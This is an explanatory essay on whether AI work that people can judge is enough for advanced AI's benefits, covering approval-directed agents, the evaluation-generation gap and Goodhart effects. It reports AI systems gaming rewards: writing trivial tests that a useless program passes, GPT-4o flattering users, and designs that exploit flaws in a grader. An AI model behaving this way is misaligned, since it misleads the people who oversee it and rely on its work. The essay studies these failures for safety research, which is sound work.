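# Whether AI work that people can evaluate is enough for the benefits sought from advanced AI

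## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Developers train modern AI systems largely by rewarding them for good work, so some person, group or procedure has to tell good work from bad. AI safety researchers call this the overseer. As long as the overseer's verdicts are reliable, a more capable AI produces better work. The difficulty begins when an AI can produce work that its overseer cannot judge, even with help from experts, institutions and tools. People want scientific results, economic growth and safety from advanced AI, and it is unclear how much of this they could get by acting only on work they can judge.

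Suppose a laboratory asks an AI to design a particle accelerator, and the AI returns two designs. The laboratory's physicists understand the first well enough to trace why each magnet sits where it does and redo the calculations. The second rests on an argument none of them can follow, but the AI predicts that it will work better. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described this kind of choice in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The laboratory can approve the second design and see whether the consequences are good. Or it can refuse whatever it doesn't understand, in which case, in Christiano's view, it permanently gives up many things its AI could do for it.

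How much the AI's prediction is worth depends a good deal on how the AI learned to make it.

### Rewarding results and rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Outcome-based training bases the reward on a measured result, so it reinforces whatever behaviour led to that result, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case, in which the Chinese company gave a language model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, sampled 16 answers to each, and used simple rules to check whether the final answer was right. Training then made answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely and the others less likely. Apart from a requirement about layout, the reward did not depend on the reasoning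 that led to the answer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek left the model's reasoning alone because, it argued, a model that copies human reasoning can do no better than its human examples and will never find better approaches that no human would take. The resulting reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. But DeepSeek measured that drop on problems where a rule can check the answer anyway, and making the language readable falls far short of making the reasoning possible for an overseer to assess.

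Outcome-based training needs an outcome that somebody can measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction to the field, says the reward can be imperfect but must be reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task. Even in mathematics, a checker may reject a correct answer because the model wrote it in an unexpected format.

Training on human approval rewards whatever people rate highly, so it can be used even for work that can't be checked against a known answer, such as advice or conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI's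 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to the combination of changes, and adds that user feedback probably made it worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

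Both methods are open to reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. In one example, a model must write tests for a program and then write the program. It can learn to write individually valid tests that all have the same correct output, so that a trivial program passes every one. The paper calls this multi-step reward hacking, because the easy tests and the trivial program earn the full reward only together. Flattery is single-step reward hacking, because one pleasing reply is enough to earn the reward.

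The physicists can't simply trust the AI's prediction because of reward hacking. When the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. But Go has an exact definition of winning. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward might be wrong, a strategy nobody understands may be a good one that humans never discovered, or a bad one that scored well because it led to situations where the reward no longer matched what people wanted. People cannot in general tell which it is.

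### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Four years before the interview, Christiano had proposed a kind of AI that would put forward the inscrutable accelerator only if its overseer would endorse doing so after long thought. In his December 2014 essay, now available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, takes the action it expects to best bring about a particular outcome.

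Hugh is the overseer, but Arthur predicts the ratings Hugh would give and rarely has to ask for them, so one Hugh can oversee many agents at once.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake, which Christiano illustrates with the example of a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse if it drives across, and also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Now suppose Hugh still gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, but gives 0.999 for stopping needlessly. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but stopping now has slightly more than 0.999, so Arthur stops. (The 0.999 is only an illustration of Christiano's advice to penalize disaster heavily and excess caution lightly.) He also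 suggested that Hugh give a high rating for crossing only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

This rule limits how well such an agent can act. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and would look good to Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than what Christiano's essay calls "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". Christiano gives the example of a chess program, which ought to make moves that are actually good, not moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Arthur sees a winning sacrifice that Hugh would still call a mistake after all his hypothetical thinking, Arthur plays something else. At the extreme, if Arthur is clever enough to know exactly what Hugh will say, it is just carrying out Hugh's instructions.

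"Hugh's ability" includes more than the phrase suggests, though. It means his ability to judge an action, with as much time, computing power and assistance as the rating process allows, and judging good work is often easier than producing it. Christiano expected approval-directed behaviour to capture the benefits of goal-directed behaviour in most situations.

He had three main reasons for accepting the limit. The first was that approval is easier to define than a goal. Giving a powerful agent the right goal requires specifying what counts as a good outcome, in principle for the entire future of the universe. Hugh only has to judge the action in front of him, and he can deal with unforeseen situations when they arise.

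The second is that the scheme seems to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Christiano predicts that Arthur would behave half-heartedly, and that people would soon notice and fix it, unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that hid the problem. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to conceal the error, because its users would otherwise correct it. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, the damage is that some of Arthur's intelligence is wasted.

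The third is that overseer and agent can improve together. Arthur can advise Hugh while Hugh does the rating, help him design a better overseer, or serve as the overseer of a more powerful successor. This works only if each overseer approves of moving to a stronger one and can recognise a real improvement.

GPT-4o offers an awkward partial test of the second reason. Thumbs-up clicks are very superficial ratings, and the model trained partly on them became a flatterer rather than lazy. Still, OpenAI noticed within days and could undo the change, which is much of what Christiano meant by failing gracefully, and a click is hardly the rating a person would give after thinking "at length". Christiano also anticipated that an agent that maximises Hugh's approval might seek out actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. He suggests making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that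 Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would endorse performing it. He thought the most important open question about the proposal was whether anyone can build an intelligent agent that way, with no goal-directed behaviour inside, and his guess was "it depends on how AI plays out".

In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped this agent with others that follow their users' short-term preferences, and wrote that their shared drawback is that "they only have as much foresight as the user". He added that this is in some sense why they are robust. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of their own deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, was less sure. As Christiano reports his objection, a system that learns to predict human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises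 some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and do something irreversible to maximise it. Christiano replied that any human would see this as a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, so the dispute is about how hard it is for a machine to recognise the same mistake. Ryan Carey, commenting on the essay, thought such agents would be robust when their actions resemble what people ordinarily do. But an agent that searches hard for the highest-rated action may choose one unlike anything people do, and a small error in the predicted rating can then be catastrophic. Carey's distinction seems right, and GPT-4o's flattery is a mild example of the second case.

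Christiano also thought that users like Hugh need to stay fairly close to their AI systems in ability, though he wrote that it is fine if a person takes a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds. He meant the arrangement to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote.

### What people stand to gain

Whether the minimum of two abilities is a serious loss depends on what people want the AI for. Four benefits come up again and again:

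- scientific results, from mathematical proofs to new medicines;
- economic output, meaning the software, designs, services and decisions that people now pay other people to produce;
- protection from dangerous AI, including systems that somebody else has built carelessly or means to misuse;
- automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research meant to make later AI systems behave as intended.

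Protection and alignment research may be the hardest of these to keep under human judgment. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a strategy of handing AIs nearly all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, along with managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, presents this as a way to cope with AI risk, but also considers the tasks open-ended and extremely hard to check.

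AI can already do some of the work on that list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports advances in coding and knowledge work and better reasoning on novel problems in mathematics and science. Anthropic has since released a stronger version. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's page on the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

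### Enough for what?

The claim that AI work people can evaluate is "enough" for one of these benefits can mean three different things, and people who disagree about it are often answering different questions.

The weakest claim is that AI work people can evaluate is enough to obtain the benefit at all. A cure for a disease meets this standard if there is some route to it, however long, on which people can tell good work from bad whenever they have to act. A benefit that can be reached only by trusting work nobody can judge would refute the claim.

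A stronger claim is that the benefit would arrive in time. Most scientific results have no hard deadline, although a patient waiting for a treatment may have one. Alignment research has to be ready before the systems it is for. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it is critical for alignment and security to mature faster than capabilities. If careful human evaluation slows alignment research while capabilities advance at full speed, a method that would have worked can arrive too late to help.

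The most demanding claim is that a developer who limits AI to work people can evaluate can match a rival who accepts no such limit. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, because nobody can take things slowly when others aren't. He then qualified this, saying that people would hurry even without rivals because most of them want nicer things next year, and that perhaps a third of the problem would remain. Redwood Research similarly says that avoiding delegation to AI becomes increasingly uncompetitive as AI systems improve.

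The laboratory with two accelerator designs could get a different answer each time. The design its physicists understand may well produce the measurements they want before their funding runs out. If a competing laboratory builds the other design and it works, that laboratory will probably publish first. If it doesn't work, the competitors will have spent their money on a machine that nobody knows how to repair.

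## What counts as work that people can evaluate?

Work is human-evaluable if people, by a stated standard and with stated help, can tell good work from bad reliably enough to act on the verdict. It is comprehensible if people can also explain why it is right. A physicist who follows every step of an accelerator design has evaluated it. So, in a weaker sense, has a technician who switches on the finished machine and measures the beam, even if nobody can explain why the design works. A usable definition has to include both kinds of evaluation, because people who argue about whether humans can judge AI's work often have one kind in mind and assume that everyone else does too.

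Suppose a company that recycles polyester asks an AI for an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. The enzyme has to break old clothes down into their chemical building blocks at 70°C. The AI returns a string of about 300 letters, each standing for one amino acid in the protein. Whether people can evaluate the design depends first on who they are.

### Who does the judging

An unaided individual can do almost nothing with the letters. But if the company makes the enzyme and drops it into a beaker with a scrap of polyester, the same person can see whether the scrap disappears. People can judge work unaided when its quality is easy to see, often in seconds. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out that a person only has to click on a web address supplied by a chatbot to find out whether it is real. Unaided judgment fails when appearance is a poor guide to quality. UK AISI,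 the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who can't tell from reading a program whether it will run. Unaided judgment also fails when the work is pleasing, as it did for the users who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A biochemist sees more in the same 300 letters. She can look for the few amino acids that do the cutting in known enzymes of this kind, and reject a design that lacks them. She probably can't tell from reading the letters how fast the enzyme will work, or whether it will survive at 70°C. Expert review like this takes hours or days, much of it spent getting to know the problem. *benchmarking real work*, a proposal for testing AI on software tasks that are hard to grade, suggests taking the tasks from jobs that engineers have just finished. An engineer who has just done the work can grade an AI's attempt much faster than someone new to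 the problem.

Experts also learn from other people's mistakes, and an AI may make different ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same institute, gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden objective. The agent saves the test in a file called scheming_test.py, and the name reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

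Institutions such as peer review, replication, audits, regulators and courts bring in people with no stake in the design. A second laboratory that makes the enzyme and gets half the reported yield has found a problem that reading alone would not reveal. A regulator may ask a question the company had no reason to ask, such as whether the enzyme's dust gives workers asthma. Courts usually get involved only after the harm. All of this takes months or years, and an institution can share its members' blind spots for much longer. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show how unreliable a whole field's judgment can be. Some questions may be beyond any panel of reviewers. For example, *three years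 of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that even peer reviewers often can't judge how much a research idea will matter, and that this becomes clear only with time.

Tools let people check things that reading and discussion can't settle. A simulation can estimate the enzyme's folded shape before anyone makes it. Once the laboratory has the protein, a standard test called an assay can measure within days how fast it works. *LLM's Verification Problem* lists calculators for arithmetic, unit tests for software and the proof checker Lean for mathematics, and argues that AI agents are progressing so rapidly on these tasks because the checks can run automatically and repeatedly. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. It counts a task as easy to verify if everyone agrees what a good solution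 is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and people can rank solutions. The polyester assay does well on most of these criteria, but it takes days rather than seconds.

But a tool checks only what someone set it up to check. An assay on clean white fabric gives people little information about dyed socks with elastic in them. An AI that writes its own tests may write ones that a useless program can pass. AI critics, which look for flaws in another AI's work, are also tools, with the added difficulty that people have to judge the critics.

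### When people judge, and what they look at

A company can test a new enzyme in a tube first or put it straight into the factory. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to colleagues at UK AISI, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a patient a new drug is a direct test, but the patient may die if the drug fails. Testing the drug in a petri dish puts nobody at risk, but the results may not match what happens in a body. Training an AI to make money involves the same trade-off. The AI could trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and finally try to raise a company's valuation by any legal means. At each step, the feedback gets more direct and the possible losses get bigger.

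It is mostly fine to judge the enzyme after it has been used. If a batch goes wrong in the factory, the company loses some money and stops. If the AI had instead designed a microbe that makes the enzyme, to be released in landfills, nobody could recover it. People would have to evaluate the microbe before its release, using indirect evidence.

People can also evaluate work by looking at how it was produced. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the physics or look into the professors who wrote it, and most people do some of both. If 40 of the last 50 enzymes an AI designed worked, a company has good reason to make the next one without anybody studying it. That reason is weaker if the first 50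 were for washing powder and the next one is for something else. Carlsmith adds that people usually have evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. That is a problem because evidence about the process matters most when the output is hard to check.

Physical results are useful evidence because, as King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the physical world isn't trying to deceive whoever runs the experiments, even though they can be noisy and hard to interpret. But an AI can still produce misleading results without meaning to. If it has spent months maximising its score on one assay, it may have found an enzyme that does well in the assay but poorly in the factory, so even an accurate assay result would be a poor measure of the enzyme's usefulness.

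### How deep the judgment has to go

The company might want a reliable verdict on whether the enzyme works, an explanation of why it works, or a prediction of every effect it will have, including on the machinery, the workers and the river behind the plant. The gaps between these three depths of judgment are large. For example, brewers and cheesemakers relied on enzymes for thousands of years before anyone knew what an enzyme was.

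Much of the disagreement about human evaluation comes from people assuming different depths of evaluation, so people who seem to disagree could all be right about the same AI-designed enzyme. Someone who says that people can obviously evaluate the enzyme is probably thinking of the assay, while someone who says they obviously can't may mean that no biochemist can explain its sequence, or that nobody can foresee what it will do in the river.

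The literature has the same mismatch. Under the rule that AI will solve whatever is easy to verify, people only need to be able to tell whether an answer is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter test in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as the oracle's track record. They argue that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks should believe a model's claim because of the content of its explanation. The laboratory that refuses any accelerator its physicists can't understand is applying this stricter test, and it would turn down some machines that work.

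Requiring people to predict every effect is too much to ask. Nobody can do that for a human-designed enzyme or a new road, so the requirement would rule out most of what people already do. It is reasonable, though, to require predictions about effects that people could not undo. For example, a company that puts a microbe in a landfill should at least be able to say whether it will stay there, even if the company can't predict everything the microbe will do.

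A different weakness of explanations is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether a person who claims to grasp a concept that a machine uses, such as a chess pattern that no human has named, can say which new positions show it. By the same test, if the AI's explanation of its enzyme is good, a biochemist who has read it should be able to say which changes to the sequence would stop the enzyme working.

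### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some tasks are hard to evaluate no matter who judges them. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. They give proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment as examples of crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and right answers that experts reliably agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

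Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. People find it hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they are very good at recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group, since people can give a reliable training signal for it. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgment about them is also systematically wrong. One of the main examples Bowkis and colleagues give is adding up evidence whose errors are correlated. Ten papers may each suggest that a new AI is safe, but if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings. The Institute thinks alignment research is full of such tasks.

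The polyester company faces questions of each kind. How much fabric the enzyme digests in an hour is a crisp question. Whether shirts made from the recycled fibre feel nice is fuzzy but easy, because people can wear them and find out. A fuzzy question that may well be hard is whether a dozen reassuring allergy studies, all on the same type of cell, show that the enzyme is safe to breathe.

Whether a task is hard to supervise depends on who judges it, though, so a better judge can change the answer. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose experiments on tasks that a specialist finds easy to supervise and a layperson finds hard. Tasks that are hard to verify also differ from tasks that are merely expensive to verify. Following workers' lung health for ten years is slow and expensive, but it would give the company a fairly clear answer. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* criticizes the division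 of tasks into easy and hard to verify, comparing it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, and one commenter there expects AI to take over the merely expensive tasks much sooner than the rest.

Carlsmith sorts work by how people check it. In "number go up" domains, they watch a metric. In normal science, they interpret experiments, which is fuzzier, but he thinks the human record there is fairly strong because experiments and mathematics keep correcting people's judgment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people think and argue but never get to see the answer, and he thinks their record is pretty weak. His account is close to that of Bowkis and colleagues, though it sounds more optimistic than their story about the aether. They all attribute most of the success of science to feedback from the world, and worry about work where that feedback is missing or comes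 too late.

### Concepts people do not have

People might also be unable to evaluate an AI's work because it uses ideas they lack. Go players could see after the game that AlphaGo's 37th move was brilliant, but according to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), they still don't have the general concept behind it. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they expect the gap to widen as machines outdo people at more things. They propose inventing new words for the machines' concepts. They concede that a long description in ordinary language might do the same job, but nobody would want to discuss houses without the word "house".

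The best empirical evidence on whether people can learn such concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for patterns that lay behind its plans and were more characteristic of its games than of human ones. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles built on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any verbal explanation, and then tried new puzzles built on the same patterns. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

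Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". That seems fair for these concepts, with some reservations. Four people is a tiny sample, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. Before the grandmasters saw any puzzles, the researchers had also removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts by testing whether they could be taught to another AI. Many of the rejected concepts may have been familiar or useless, but the experiment can't show whether people could have learned them. The grandmasters learned to find the moves, which doesn't show that they could explain them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what their examples of a single concept have in common.

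Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for ideas that people could never grasp, however well explained. They conjecture that such concepts don't matter much, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form says that people could understand everything important about how these AIs behave, given enough time, good concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought. The weak form says "most" instead of "everything". They acknowledge that they offer no argument for either form. They find some encouragement in an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, which found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had never seen a human game. Perhaps learning to play chess well leads any player to some of the same ideas.

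Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suspect that researchers find familiar concepts because those are what they look for. Many standard methods need a human label before the search can start. Pierucci and colleagues outline a way to search without one, in which researchers find a stable pattern of activity inside a model, alter it, and measure how the model's behaviour changes, without claiming to know what the pattern means. They also argue mathematically that if a model's possible internal states form an infinite set, there are more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are finite descriptions in any language, so some divisions have no description.

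This proves less than it might seem to. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most of these divisions are arbitrary and leave open whether any trained model uses one that people couldn't understand. The same reasoning would apply to the possible states of a tank of dissolved polyester, and chemists work with those states successfully.

The dispute makes little difference for the enzyme, because the assay gives the same number whether or not the AI was thinking in terms a biochemist could learn. It matters when people have only the AI's argument to evaluate. If the AI's case for releasing its microbe depends on an idea nobody can grasp, and no experiment would be safe to run, people can check little besides the AI's record.

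### When the judge is another AI

Now suppose the company has a second AI that reads every enzyme design and its safety file and returns "approve" or "reject". A manager reads the verdict. Has a human evaluated the enzyme?

On one view, people can evaluate work by using an AI judge, just as they can measure temperature by reading a thermometer, and the people who checked the judge are the ones who did the evaluating. Carlsmith describes how people could build such a judge. They run a slow and expensive evaluation, with whatever experts and assistance it needs, and train an AI to imitate its verdicts. If the AI agrees with the full procedure on new cases, a manager who uses it gets much the same judgment that a roomful of specialists would have given, only faster.

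The other answer is that those people evaluated the AI reviewer, and nobody evaluated the enzyme. Unlike a thermometer and the liquid it measures, the reviewer and the AI that designed the enzyme may have a lot in common. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AIs with shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), shared data or shared training methods tend to make correlated errors, so the reviewer may approve the designer's mistakes. A reviewer that learned from human verdicts may also copy the specialists' blind spots. And its agreement with the specialists on last year's enzymes is weak evidence that it can judge an enzyme unlike any they saw.

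The definition of human-evaluable work supports the first answer, but only while people can find out when the reviewer is wrong. A company that sends every twentieth approved enzyme to an outside laboratory can reasonably say that its people are evaluating the work. If it stopped doing so three years ago because the reviewer had never made a mistake, it cannot know whether the reviewer has made any since.

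## How can an AI limited to what people can judge still outdo them?

Recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Researchers call this difference the evaluation-generation gap, and it is the main reason to expect that an AI held to human judgment could outdo the people who judge it. For example, a biochemist who could never design a good enzyme may still be able to recognise one. If an AI gives her a hundred designs and her company uses only the one she judges best, it can end up with a better enzyme than she or her colleagues would have made.

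In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives everyday examples of things that are easier to judge than to do. People who couldn't build a smartphone can compare two of them, and football fans can tell who is winning. His most informative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet review committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Some of that agreement could come from chance or shared prejudice. The conference rejects most papers, so two committees that accepted the same small share at random would also agree more than half the time. Even so, the reviews provide a fair amount of information for about 1% of the effort of writing the paper.

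There is some evidence that AI models, too, can judge work better than they can produce it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve hard mathematical problems and then check their own solutions step by step, with human annotators marking both. The models consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. A model that approved every step would have had the same score on both, so the result shows only that the models caught some of their own mistakes. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work on tasks where models were better at generating than at verifying.

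### Problems whose solutions are quick to check

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Roughly speaking, NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and P is the class for which it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe P is smaller than NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

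The analogy has an obvious weakness, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theory gives no reason to think that designing an enzyme or running a company is like that. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of the gap, made this point with an example where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains how checking can be harder than generating. Whoever generates an answer needs only one that is correct, which gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, while whoever checks may have to deal with borderline cases.

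Christiano replied to Wentworth with the example of a pile of sand. If somebody asks for a pile more than six inches tall, it is easy to make one that is twelve inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. The person who asked can avoid that decision by asking for a taller pile, just as they can send back a program if they can't tell whether it stops.

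This seems right, and it matters for AI. The biochemist doesn't need to classify every possible string of amino acids, as long as enough of the good designs are clear enough for her to approve. Her problem would be a bad design that looks clearly good, because she would have no reason to send it back. Wentworth made a similar point in his answer to the sand example, saying that an adversary may be searching for cases that fool the checker.

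### The best of a hundred

The biochemist's gain depends on how good her judgment is, and it can be calculated with some simplifying assumptions. Suppose the true quality of the AI's designs follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She scores each design as its true quality plus random noise, which is also normally distributed and is independent of quality. Let *r* be the correlation between score and quality, which would be 1 if she made no errors and 0 if her scores were worthless.

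A design that scores *z* standard deviations above average has an expected quality of *r* × *z*. The highest of 100 scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the design she picks has an expected quality of about 2.5 × *r*. At a correlation of 0.7, that is about 1.8, which is better than roughly 96% of the AI's designs. At 0.3, it is about 0.75, which is better than roughly 77%.

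A correlation of 0.7 is a fairly modest requirement, since it means that the noise in her scores varies about as much as the quality does. If the AI's designs are only as good as experts' on average, and vary as much, a fairly noisy judge can still use the AI to get a design that only about one in 25 expert designs would match.

The table gives the expected quality of the winning design as the search widens. The last column adds a rare flaw in the judging.

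| Designs | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7, with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | 1.16 | 0.00 |

Without the flaw, more designs always help, but the gains shrink quickly. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 would need about 200 million designs to do as well as the better judge does with 100. Improving the judging would take far less effort. Averaging the scores of ten judges at 0.3 gives a correlation of about 0.7 if their errors are independent, but it doesn't help if they all make the same errors.

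A developer can also train the AI on the winning designs, so that the next hundred are better on average, and then repeat the process. This could take the AI well past its judges, but each round is likely to gain less than the one before. As the designs become more alike in quality, the same noise makes the better ones harder to identify. If the spread in quality halves and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls from 0.7 to about 0.44, and the best of 100 is only about 0.55 above the new average, on the original scale.

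### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

For the rare flaw in the last column, suppose the company trains a program to imitate the biochemist's scores, because she can't read 10,000 designs. The program scores 999 designs out of 1,000 as well as she does. The remaining design contains some pattern that adds between 20 and 1,000 to its score, whatever its quality.

With 100 designs, there is about a 10% chance that one of them has the pattern, so the average result is only slightly worse. With 10,000 designs, about ten will have it, and one of those ten is practically certain to win. It wins because of the size of its error, so its expected quality is the same as that of a design picked at random, and the company gains nothing from generating 10,000 designs. The company would also have had trouble predicting this, because a test of the program on 100 ordinary designs has a 90% chance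 of missing the pattern.

This is a crude case of a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose extreme values are not very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version for scores that are the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises, because an enormous score is most likely the result of a single enormous error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality rises without limit, because an enormous score usually takes high quality as well as some luck.

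Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two language-model graders of the time looked light-tailed, but warned that later graders might differ. The encouraging half of their result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they conceded is probably not the case in practice.

Marking out of ten limits how wrong a person's score can be, but this doesn't help much if they give a worthless design ten and the best honest one nine.

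A developer who watches only the scores may think everything is going well, because the winning score can climb faster just when it has stopped reflecting quality. The highest of *n* normally distributed errors grows roughly with the square root of log *n*, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that it can grow much faster when the tails are heavy, for instance with the square of log *n*. They propose penalising a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour, using a measure more sensitive to rare extremes than the usual one. In their experiments, this kept the scores closer to those of a more trusted grader. However, their theorem about picking the best of *n* limits how far the score can rise, which does not guarantee quality.

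### Air conditioners and ciphers

Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and Christiano is about whether real judgments are more like the first column or the last. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers things in his house that he has bought, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed but that make his life worse. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He thinks that people who delegate work to AI will have the same trouble, because they won't "know what to pay attention to".

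*Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes his favourite example, a portable air conditioner he found by sorting Amazon's listings by customer rating. It averaged 4.7 stars out of 5, but it had only one hose, which blew hot air out of the window. That air came from the room, so warm air from outside leaked in to replace it. Customers presumably felt the cold air coming out of the front and were satisfied.

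An official rating doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Preregistration*, Wentworth's plan for his own test, traces the claim that one-hose units are 20–30% less efficient largely to an American efficiency rating. That rating gives 80% of the weight to conditions in which the air outside is only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer than the air inside, when the leak hardly matters.

One reply to Wentworth was that he had argued that checking is hard, when the claim at issue is that checking is easier than making. A refrigerator's hidden flaws would count against that claim only if noticing them were harder than building a better refrigerator. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer his air conditioner example. A shopper only has to choose between one hose and two, not build an air conditioner, and the customer ratings were a poor guide to that choice. Averaging thousands of ratings doesn't help, because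 the customers all overlooked the same thing.

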